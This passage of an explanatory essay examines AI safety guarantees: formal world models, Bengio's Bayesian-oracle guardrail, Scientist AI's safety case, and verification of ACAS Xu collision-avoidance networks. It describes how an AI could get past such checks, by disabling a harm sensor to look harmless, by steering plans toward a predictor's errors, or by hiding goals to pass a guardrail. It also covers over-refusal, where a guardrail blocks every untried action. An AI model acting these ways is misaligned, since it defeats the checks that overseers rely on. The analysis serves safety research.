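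The blackout supports parts of both arguments. The physics was understood, as Omohundro would expect, but Dickson was right about the data. According to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, the panel's factual report of October 2025 left some of the disconnections unexplained. If investigators could not establish within five months why some generators had stopped, a verifier would have struggled to predict it the day before. A better theorem-prover cannot supply device settings that nobody recorded, although AI might help to collect them.

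Omohundro's point about design seems the more useful one for grids. When it announced its findings, the panel recommended steps that are already technically possible, such as better voltage control and closer monitoring (ENTSO-E, 2026). If every household inverter has to stay connected within a fixed range of voltages, and inspectors check that it does, engineers can rely on one rule instead of modelling millions of unknown settings. They can narrow the gap between a model and reality by making the world more predictable, and could do the same for a data centre that houses an AI. Making a whole society predictable enough for a proof would be very difficult, and most people would not want it.

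### The framework's three answers

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody can model the world well enough, and they give three answers. One is to include the uncertainty in the model, for example by having W return a set of possible distributions.

This could have helped in Spain. Suppose the grid needs its power stations to absorb 800 units of reactive power, and each plant promises 100. If the model assumes each plant will deliver 100, nine plants supply 900 and the plan passes. If the model allows each plant to deliver between 70 and 100, nine plants might supply only 630, so the verifier rejects the plan. The plan would need twelve plants to pass, which supply at least 840. The three extra plants cost money, but the operator would have known about the shortfall the day before.

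However, someone has to suspect that the plants may not deliver what was promised before they would choose the range from 70 to 100. The method handles numbers known to be uncertain well, but it doesn't account for a device missing from the model unless the modeller adds a general allowance for unknown disturbances, and the size of that allowance is another guess. For a system that acts on everything at once, a realistic allowance might be so wide that the method rejects every plan.

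They also answer that a dangerous AI would itself need accurate models of the world to carry out a catastrophic plan. If such models are possible, the gatekeeper can have them too, and if not, the AI is less dangerous. The argument is somewhat convincing for long, secret plans in which every step must go right. But nobody planned the blackout, and an AI running a grid could cause the same accident because its model was poor.

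Even a deliberate attacker has an easier task than the gatekeeper, because the attacker needs to understand only one route to a disaster and the gatekeeper has to cover them all. The attacker can also try something, watch what happens and adjust, so it may never need a model that predicts far ahead. If the AI does have an excellent model, people would still have to extract it in a readable form and make sure that the AI has not altered it.

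Their last answer is that every safety method rests on assumptions, and formal methods at least put them in writing. This is true, since people who rely on tests assume, often without saying so, that the tests resemble later use. People can also check a written assumption. Red Eléctrica explicitly assumed that every generator obeys the rules, so investigators could compare that assumption with what the generators did. But they did this only after the blackout, so writing the assumption down had not protected anyone from it.

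There is good reason to prefer a proof with stated assumptions to a test with hidden ones if somebody is going to build the system anyway. Under a ban, governments can also choose not to have the system built. Someone who wants to lift the ban therefore has to show that the assumptions are likely to be true, and ordinary experience is weak evidence of that when an AI searches for unusual states.

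## A cautious predictor that bounds the probability of harm

The plan for the Spanish grid relied on a single model of how power stations behave, and that model was wrong. Yoshua Bengio wants AI systems to consider many theories of the world, weigh each by how well it explains the evidence, and refuse an action if a plausible theory rates it as too dangerous. He was the lead signatory of an open letter asking large technology companies to pause training their powerful models for six months. The companies did not pause, and in spring 2024 he began the work that became LawZero, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero launched in June 2025 as a nonprofit for AI that is safe by design (LawZero, 2025). Its main project, Scientist AI, is a predictor that estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own.

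In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics of using such a predictor as a guardrail, a gatekeeper that relies on the predictor's estimate of the chance of harm.

### Three theories about a water pipe

A theory, written τ, is a complete account of how the world produces observations, so it gives a probability to any data D that somebody might collect. The learner starts with a prior P(τ), which is the weight each theory gets before any data come in. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the weight after the data:

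P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Suppose an AI that runs a town's water supply proposes raising the pressure in an old main to save energy. Nobody can see the pipe, but there are three theories about its condition. Each gives the probability that the leak alarm stays silent on a given day at the current pressure, and the probability that the pipe bursts if the pressure goes up. The alarm has been silent for ten days.

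| Theory | Prior | Chance of a silent day | Posterior after ten silent days | Chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.622 | 0.0001 |
| Worn | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.330 | 0.001 |
| Cracked | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.15 |

For the cracked pipe, 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.035, and dividing by the total for all three theories (0.727) gives 0.048. The average prediction for a burst is then

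0.622 × 0.0001 + 0.330 × 0.001 + 0.048 × 0.15 ≈ 0.0076.

If the town's limit is 0.01, the action counts as safe under the average prediction. But if the pipe is cracked, the risk is 0.15, fifteen times the limit.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails when that person is in the minority. Adopting the committee's highest estimate never underestimates the risk, but it lets the member with the most far-fetched theory block every action. So the problem is to find which members one can safely ignore.

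Write H = 1 for the event that harm occurs, x for the proposed action and its circumstances, and τ\* for the true theory. The simpler theorem covers data that are independent samples from one unchanging source. Let τ̃ be the theory for which the product P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) is largest. Once there are enough data,

P(H = 1 | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D).

With enough data, the true risk is almost certainly no higher than the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk. This is because the true theory almost certainly has the largest posterior by then, so any theory that predicts a lower risk than the true one has a smaller product. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

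An AI's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The general theorem therefore uses a set of theories. Rank them by posterior, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. Call the kept set S. If α < δ × P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action x,

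P(H = 1 | x, τ\*, D) ≤ the largest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) for any τ in S.

Here δ accounts for the possibility of misleading evidence. The probability that evidence ever pushes the true theory's posterior below δ times its prior is at most δ.

Suppose δ = 0.05 for the pipe. The smallest prior is 0.1, so α has to be below 0.005, say 0.004. After ten silent days all three theories are in S, the largest estimate is 0.15, and the guardrail blocks the action. On the fortieth silent day the posterior of "cracked" drops to 0.0038 and the theory leaves S. The largest remaining estimate is 0.001, so the AI may raise the pressure. If the pipe is cracked after all, the chance of forty silent days was 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, which is within the 5 percent allowed. The simpler theorem's rule also blocks the action on day ten, and would keep blocking it until day sixty. If the pipe is sound, waiting has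 cost the town a month or two of savings.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both theorems require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Suppose the ground under the pipe is sinking, which never sets off the alarm but makes a burst likely at higher pressure. No theory on the list includes this, and more days without an alarm will not add one that does. The sinking ground is outside the model, like the gutter pipe and the water tank.

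Bengio and colleagues show how badly learning can go in that situation. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories: that the coin favours heads by some margin, or that it favours tails by the same margin. The posterior swings between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each infinitely often.

LawZero addresses this by making the list of theories enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, so the list includes every known scientific model. A theory's prior weight falls exponentially with its length. The larger list makes it much more plausible that the true theory has some weight, but that weight may be tiny, and the general theorem needs α to be smaller still.

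Suppose each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits. Its prior is then about 10⁻³⁰¹, and with δ at 1 percent, α has to be below about 10⁻³⁰³. We can then add a clause to the best theory found so far, saying that a particular untried action will cause a disaster. If the clause takes 100 bits, the new theory fits all the data equally well and has about 10⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. That is far more than enough for inclusion in S, so the guardrail blocks the action. The same kind of clause can be written for any untried action, so the guardrail blocks them all.

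The 2024 paper lists overcaution of this kind as an open problem. One suggestion is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour so that the AI can learn which actions are acceptable. A designer can also raise α to a practical value, but then the theorem no longer applies unless the truth has a large prior.

The theorems also assume an exactly computed posterior. Computing it takes a minute for three theories but is impossible for every possible computer program, so Bengio's group plans to train neural networks to approximate it. The network's error is then an unknown, like the hard-to-measure ε in the power grid formula (1 − ε)ⁿ.

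### Slot machines that explode

In the 2024 paper's experiment, an agent plays a slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each one is a theory. Payouts vary randomly around each lever's average, with a standard deviation of 1. If a payout exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The best-paying levers are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates cases where profit conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

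They compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that uses the average prediction and with one that is given the true theory. With α close to 0, the general rule rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and the machine often exploded. With α in between, it performed much like the average-prediction guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The simpler rule, whose assumptions do not hold in this game, was about as conservative as the general rule with a low α.

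These results give only weak support for the cautious bound. It did not clearly beat the ordinary average, even though the true theory was certain to be on the list and the posterior was easy to compute. Since each theory's prior is 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing in this game once α exceeds about 0.001. At higher values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but mainly for the less dangerous levers. For levers with a true risk of 0.5, a high α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

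Even with perfect knowledge, the cheating guardrail often let the machine explode when the limit was as loose as 0.1 per pull. If all 25 pulls carried a 0.1 risk of explosion, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

Excess caution doesn't reliably make a system safe either. In a simulated driving test in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), the language model GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, scored 0.94 on a scale of overcaution where 0 is best, and still failed in 59.4 percent of runs. The researchers' guardrail, trained on the long-term consequences of actions, scored 0.01 and failed in 18.8 percent. It succeeded in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 85.2 percent for a version with privileged information. Good estimates mattered more than readiness to refuse, but an 18.8 percent failure rate is too high to support a guarantee.

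### When the predictor has to learn what harm is

The disputes over defining harm also arise here in a different form, because the predictor may have to learn the concept from data. Bengio and colleagues require some process that reports when harm has happened, but they do not require developers to write down a definition.

Suppose a sensor records burst pipes. One theory defines harm as a burst pipe, and another defines it as a recorded burst. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weight stays at the prior. If the sensor fails, the data fit the second theory better and the learner gives that theory more weight, so an AI that disabled the sensor would look harmless.

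The cautious set offers a partial defence. With a small enough α, it keeps both theories until the first failure. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the AI's first attempt. This works only if such a theory is on the list with a reasonable weight, and it doesn't help if lightning destroys the sensor before the AI tries to tamper with it.

In the 2026 safety case, the designers choose the harmful event and describe it in ordinary language, such as the system escaping human oversight. The predictor can assign probabilities to several readings of that description. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", meaning getting an AI to want what people want. They reply that their definition need not be that good, because nobody trains the predictor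 to cause or avoid the event. This is a fair reply for the predictor, but a strong agent whose plans must pass the guardrail still has a reason to find harms that the definition leaves out, like the factory AI with its list of ten pollutants.

### A safety case for the predictor itself

A predictor with hidden goals could rate a dangerous plan as safe to get it past the guardrail. Scientist AI's designers try to prevent such goals from forming. Bengio and twelve colleagues set out the approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and the 2026 paper turns it into a formal argument.

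The design depends on two features of its training. First, the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor has to explain what people write and is not rewarded for imitating it. A page from the Flat Earth Society becomes evidence about what the society claims. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property Bengio calls consequence invariance. Separate, auditable code handles any actions.

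The central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All the predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into groups with roughly equal training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The bound is useful only if R and C are small.

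Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R should be tiny with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For many users to be severely harmed, the guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 crucial messages for each of 100 users, making 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

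They stress that this is only an illustration, and that the theorem does not assume independence. But independence matters a great deal, because neural networks learn general rules, and one mistaken rule (for example, that flattery is harmless) could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred learned that rule, the share would be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their sparsity argument can fail if harmful errors match patterns that are common among predictors with the same training error. They reply that training contains no signal that favours harmful patterns over others. That is a good reason to expect fewer of them than under today's methods, but it doesn't give a number.

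Nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. The paper proposes a test in which researchers train many predictors, group them by training error and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) presented such experiments as proposals. In November 2026, LawZero's research page describes three papers, only one of which reports experiments. Those experiments test whether language models can detect changes to their own internal signals.

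### What the two arguments leave uncovered

The safety case covers hidden goals but not misuse or honest mistakes. It measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by what actually happens, so a predictor that approves the higher pressure counts as safe if the data contain no sign of the sinking ground.

The cautious bound was meant to deal with ignorance, but the 2026 guardrail does not use it. Its predictor instead approximates the average over theories, which made the pipe look safe. The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm too far above the odds if the system stayed silent. If the designers permit anything short of doubling the odds, an answer may raise a background risk of one in a million to almost two in a million, or a background risk of 50 percent to almost 67 percent. Bengio and colleagues assume that staying silent is the conservative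 choice, and say that settings where it isn't need a separate analysis. They also say that someone has to check the combined effect of a series of approved answers.

The guardrail can allow for approximation error by leaving a margin. If the network's estimate is never off by more than 0.004 and the limit is 0.01, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 0.006, so it would reject the pipe's 0.0076. But setting the margin requires knowing the maximum error, and the accuracy result shows only that, with enough computation, confident errors become rare among the questions people actually ask. The network could still make a few serious errors on unusual questions, and an agent that searches for plans with low estimated risk will tend to find those errors. The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems.

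One argument connects the guardrail to the true risk but assumes a perfect posterior, and the other deals with imperfect networks but not with the true risk. A government deciding whether to lift a ban still lacks a theorem that covers both imperfect networks and the true risk.

### A predictor stronger than its users

The 2024 bound holds for every action at every moment, however cleverly an adversary chooses the action, much as seL4's isolation theorem holds for every program. So if the bound's assumptions were true, it would limit the risk of each action a superhuman agent could propose.

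To satisfy them, though, the predictor would have to foresee the consequences of plans that no human understands, so it would probably need to be superhuman too. The Statement on Superintelligence defines superintelligence by performance on cognitive tasks and doesn't exempt systems that only predict. Bengio, who signed it, sees Scientist AI partly as a research tool for building superintelligent systems more safely. A ban that followed the Statement's wording could cover Scientist AI as well.

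A superhuman predictor could also influence people through its answers, as a boxed AI could. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) suggests limiting such a system to a short list of answers believed to be safe. A guardrail that can only allow or block actions comes close to this, although a long series of its decisions could still steer events.

Predictions can also make themselves true. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing, but a published forecast above 50 percent would start a panic and raise the chance to 90 percent. Forecasts of 5 and 90 percent would both be accurate. A predictor trained on the results of its own forecasts might learn to make forecasts that lead to more predictable outcomes. Bengio and colleagues answer that their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and that the separate, audited code should choose between such forecasts by stated criteria, such as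 lower harm.

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie about its beliefs, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The 2026 paper adds that the predictor should state its reasoning in sentences whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, but acknowledges that beliefs with no verbal form could escape this check. The argument that the predictor won't lie assumes that its training worked, which is what people would want to verify if it were superhuman.

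Users can misread even an honest estimate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent handling an appeal to restore a removed video. When a forecasting tool returned a risk score of zero, the agent concluded that all the procedural conditions had been met and filed the dispute. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer among several, and one that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

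### Learned models that a checker can read

Another line of work keeps the learned model small enough for a conventional verifier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn a simplified model of their surroundings, measure how far it departs from what they observe, and pass the model to the verifier. The resulting certificate would cover both whether the model meets the specification and how accurate the model is. An agent would update the certificate as it learned.

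Many guardrails built on learned models lack this. *DreamGuard* (2026), for example, compresses an agent's history into a string of numbers, predicts how they will change, and passes, holds or blocks each action based on risk scores. Developers can calibrate the scores against past cases, but the model has no list of states for a verifier to check.

Delgrange also describes a method that resembles Bengio's cautious set. The agent keeps every model consistent with its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. So far this works mainly for small problems with a great deal of data. For unfamiliar situations, he suggests that a language model could write candidate world models as short programs, and a verifier would check them and return counterexamples. This is close to the workflow Dalrymple planned for Safeguarded AI.

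His paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments. He notes that existing estimates of model error often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that conditions stay the same. Estimates from old grid records have the same weakness. His example is a warehouse robot that has learned to deliver packages along the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model rates the shortcut as safe only because the robot has hardly been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. A good verifier would mark the route as uncertified, and someone would then have to watch the shortcut for a while or keep the robot out of it.

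## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks that passed their proofs and failed in the loop

Delgrange's proposal gives the verifier a simplified model of what an agent has learned. Researchers have also tried to verify neural networks directly, often using as a test case an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. In 2017 one team proved that the system's networks had several sensible properties. Five years later another team showed that the same networks could steer an aircraft into a near-collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line.

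### What the networks advise

Large airliners carry equipment that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xu is a newer system of this kind for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means do nothing, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

The advisory depends on seven numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and the previous advisory. The designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft equipment, so they tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that imitate it and need less than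 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft are at the same height (nine values). Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on 0. Engineers call this rule ReLU:

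ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The ReLU activation function makes each neuron either active or inactive, and the network's formula changes whenever a neuron switches. Without ReLU, the whole network would be a single linear formula, and a standard method could quickly find its highest and lowest outputs.

### A proof by cases

A network of two neurons shows what a verifier has to do. It comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, and has one input x and one output y:

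n₁ = max(0, x)

n₂ = max(0, −x)

y = n₁ + n₂

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Looking at each neuron separately doesn't work, because each can be as high as 1, which only shows that y is at most 2. She therefore splits the problem into two cases:

- If n₁ is active, x is at least 0. Then n₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1.
- If n₁ is inactive, x is at most 0. Then n₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is at most 1.

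This proves the property with one split, because settling n₁ also settled n₂. But a verifier that tried both states of all 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Their program, Reluplex, puts off splitting for as long as it can. While searching for a counterexample, it temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. Suppose the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. Since y is too low, it raises y to 0.5, which requires n₁ to be 0.5. That conflicts with x, which is still 0, so it raises x to 0.5. With n₂ at 0, all the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found such an x without splitting. It splits on a neuron only after correcting that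 neuron's values five times. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

On the aircraft networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one:

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
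| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
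| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is the same or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |
| Three more checks of consistent advice | Each proved for 1 network | 83 hours |

The property that failed on 35 networks was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and the researchers later decided this was acceptable. The other failure was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

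### Backwards from a collision

None of the ten properties refers to collisions. Katz and colleagues suggested that later work check whether following the advice keeps aircraft apart. Bak and Tran did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) by studying the networks in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's position and the new position determines the next advisory.

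They started with near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each of the five advisories, and kept only the positions where the networks would have given that advisory. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier positions remained, that near collision could not happen. If they got back to positions more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, they had found a way for the networks to allow a near collision.

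There are infinitely many positions, so Bak and Tran rounded them to a grid before passing them to the network, and one run gives the advisory for a whole cell. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, all possible collisions can be divided into 1,267,200 pieces.

They also made the problem as easy as they could for the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder never turns. A real system would have to handle much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

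The search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a slow aircraft is told to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the two still collide. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network's advisory turns it back. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's direction crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, where the network's angle input jumps from −π to π even though the real situation has barely changed.

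The proved properties don't rule out these failures because each one concerns a single run of a network. For example, one property is that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A network that advised a strong left turn and a strong right turn in alternate seconds would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight on. Whether aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and how the aircraft move between them, and the 2017 proofs contained no equation for aircraft motion.

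Simulation found some of these failures but missed the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulated encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same height throughout, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When they started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so a batch had about a 93 percent chance of finding none. In all 150 million simulations of that kind, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

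Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The lower end of that range is about 680 miles per hour, so the guarantee is of little use to most drones. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second get 2,400 feet closer between checks, and the danger zone is only 1,000 feet across. According to Bak and Tran, a standard extension that enlarges the sets of positions would cover the time between checks.

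### Rounding errors

Reluplex doesn't guarantee soundness even for single runs, because it calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues used rounding because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and they added checks to keep the error small.

The networks also run on rounded numbers. In the 32-bit format many of them use, adding 0.00000003 to 1 gives exactly 1. If the best advisory leads the next by a margin that small, rounding can change which one the network picks, so a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft.

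This can happen to properties that researchers have proved. One common property is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if no input changes by more than a small amount δ. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained image classifiers, adjusted the brightness of test images and found small changes that altered the answer even though a verifier had certified that none could. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes similar violations around unadjusted images.

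Engineers can fix this with arithmetic that tracks its own rounding error, or by verifying the exact calculation the computer will perform. Jia and Rinard also point out that an attacker could design a network so that rounding hides its faults. That matters if people ever use such proofs to decide whether to accept a network that a more capable AI built.

### Contracts between the parts

Bak and Tran dealt with the composition gap by analysing the networks and the aircraft together. This gets harder as systems grow, and engineers would prefer to prove each part separately and then combine the results. Their method for this is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract, which consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that it must meet whenever the assumption holds. For a collision-avoidance system, the contracts might be:

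- Sensor: if the intruder is within ten nautical miles, the reported position is within 100 feet of the true one.
- Network: if the reported position is within 100 feet of the true one, the advisory belongs to a set of safe advisories for the true situation.
- Aircraft: if every advisory belongs to that set, the aircraft never comes within 500 feet of the intruder.

Together these prove that the aircraft stays clear, as long as the intruder first comes into range ten nautical miles away. The sensor and the network can be analysed separately because the sensor guarantees exactly what the network's contract assumes. The 2017 properties would not fit into this chain because they guarantee that an advisory is not "clear of conflict", but the aircraft's contract needs a safe advisory.

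The obvious remedy is to write the contracts in the opposite order. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts with the safety property of the whole system and derives the network's specification from it. One tool checks that the network meets this specification, and another proves that the rest of the system is safe with any network that does. If engineers later retrain the network, they need to repeat only the first check.

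A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) includes this in the definition, so a part whose assumption is false satisfies its contract whatever it does. *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2020) gives the simple example of a contract that assumes one input is never 0 and doesn't specify what happens if it is. So somebody has to prove every assumption, either from another part's guarantee or from facts about the world. A large system has too many assumptions to track by hand, so tools such as *Pacti* (2023) express contracts as lists of constraints that a computer can combine.

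Learned parts often have no specification to put in a contract, as with the camera software that has to recognise pedestrians. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, suggests a bound on the network's error, which the planning software could then assume. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues found a partial solution for cars that brake automatically. They analyse the car once with a detector that is always right and once with a detector that is always wrong. The detector's mistakes don't matter in situations where the car is safe both times, and a better detector wouldn't help where it is unsafe both times, so they need to examine the network only where the two results differ. They used this method to look for failures, and finding none would not prove the car safe.

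Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose part A guarantees that its output is at most 1 if part B's output is at most 1, and B guarantees the same for its own output if A's is at most 1. Both contracts hold even if both outputs are 10, because both assumptions are then false. The circle is harmless if both outputs start at or below 1 and each guarantee applies one step later than its assumption. The bound is then an invariant, like the 95 cm in the water tank.

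Two drones flying side by side show when this works. Let x and y be how far each has drifted from its planned path. Every second each drone halves its own drift but also reacts to the other's, with a strength c:

x′ = 0.5x + c·y

y′ = 0.5y + c·x

Either drone returns to its path if its neighbour stays on course. For the pair, the contract would be that if neither drift exceeds some distance E now, each drone's drift will not exceed E a second from now. In the worst case, a drone's drift after that second is 0.5E + cE, so the contract holds only if c is at most 0.5. With c = 0.4, the larger drift shrinks by at least 10 percent each second. With c = 0.6, two drones that are both 10 metres off to the same side will be 11 metres off a second later and more than a kilometre off after 50 seconds.

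When c is 0.4, the larger drift is a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs. A system that has one will settle down. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) uses contracts to address the general problem of combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system into one for the whole. This is a real advance for feedback loops, which are the hard case for composition. But the contracts have to include c, so somebody must know that the two drones affect each other and how strongly.

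The most serious problems come from interactions that no contract covers. The verified kernel had this problem with timing and memory chips, and the two water tanks had it with their shared drain. The collision-avoidance proof has a similar problem. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight, but an intruder carrying the same system will turn as soon as it gets an advisory, so each aircraft breaks the assumption behind the other's proof by following its own advice.

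### Annual competition results

The 2017 proofs took Reluplex hours or days. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple baseline program solved 1,551, so nearly half the problems are now easy.

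The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which is some evidence that AI will make verifiers better quickly. It also raises the question of whether to trust a verifier that an AI wrote. A proof certificate would answer that question, but the competition doesn't require one, and the organisers call requiring certificates a longer-term goal. For now, they mostly detect errors when one program claims a proof and another finds a valid counterexample. They recorded one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

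The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but a network's size is a poor guide to the strength of the proof. The largest, an image classifier called VGG16, appears in 18 problems about whether small changes to between one and all of its 150,528 input values can make it misclassify a particular picture. A proof would cover only that picture and slightly altered versions of it. The problems closest to Bak and Tran's question are about whether a controlled system stays safe or stable, and they use tiny networks. One set has between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs, and another, about the stability of a small drone, has 275 parameters.

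Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for small images that labels 83.5 percent of them correctly. For 66 percent of all the images, a verifier can prove that the label stays correct under tiny changes to the image. When the permitted changes are four times as large, the corresponding network labels 57.2 percent correctly, and the proofs cover 35.5 percent of images. Even for networks trained this way, the winning program failed to answer about 5 percent of the questions within 1,000 seconds each.

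### Proofs about language models

Chatbots run on transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Proofs about transformers have begun with very small models. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on how often one such model correctly picks the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but even for lists of four numbers below 64 it takes about 16.8 million runs.

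A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works, for example that it pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then needs to bound only how far each part of the network departs from that description. The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed more understanding and usually gave weaker bounds, but a more accurate understanding improved the bounds.

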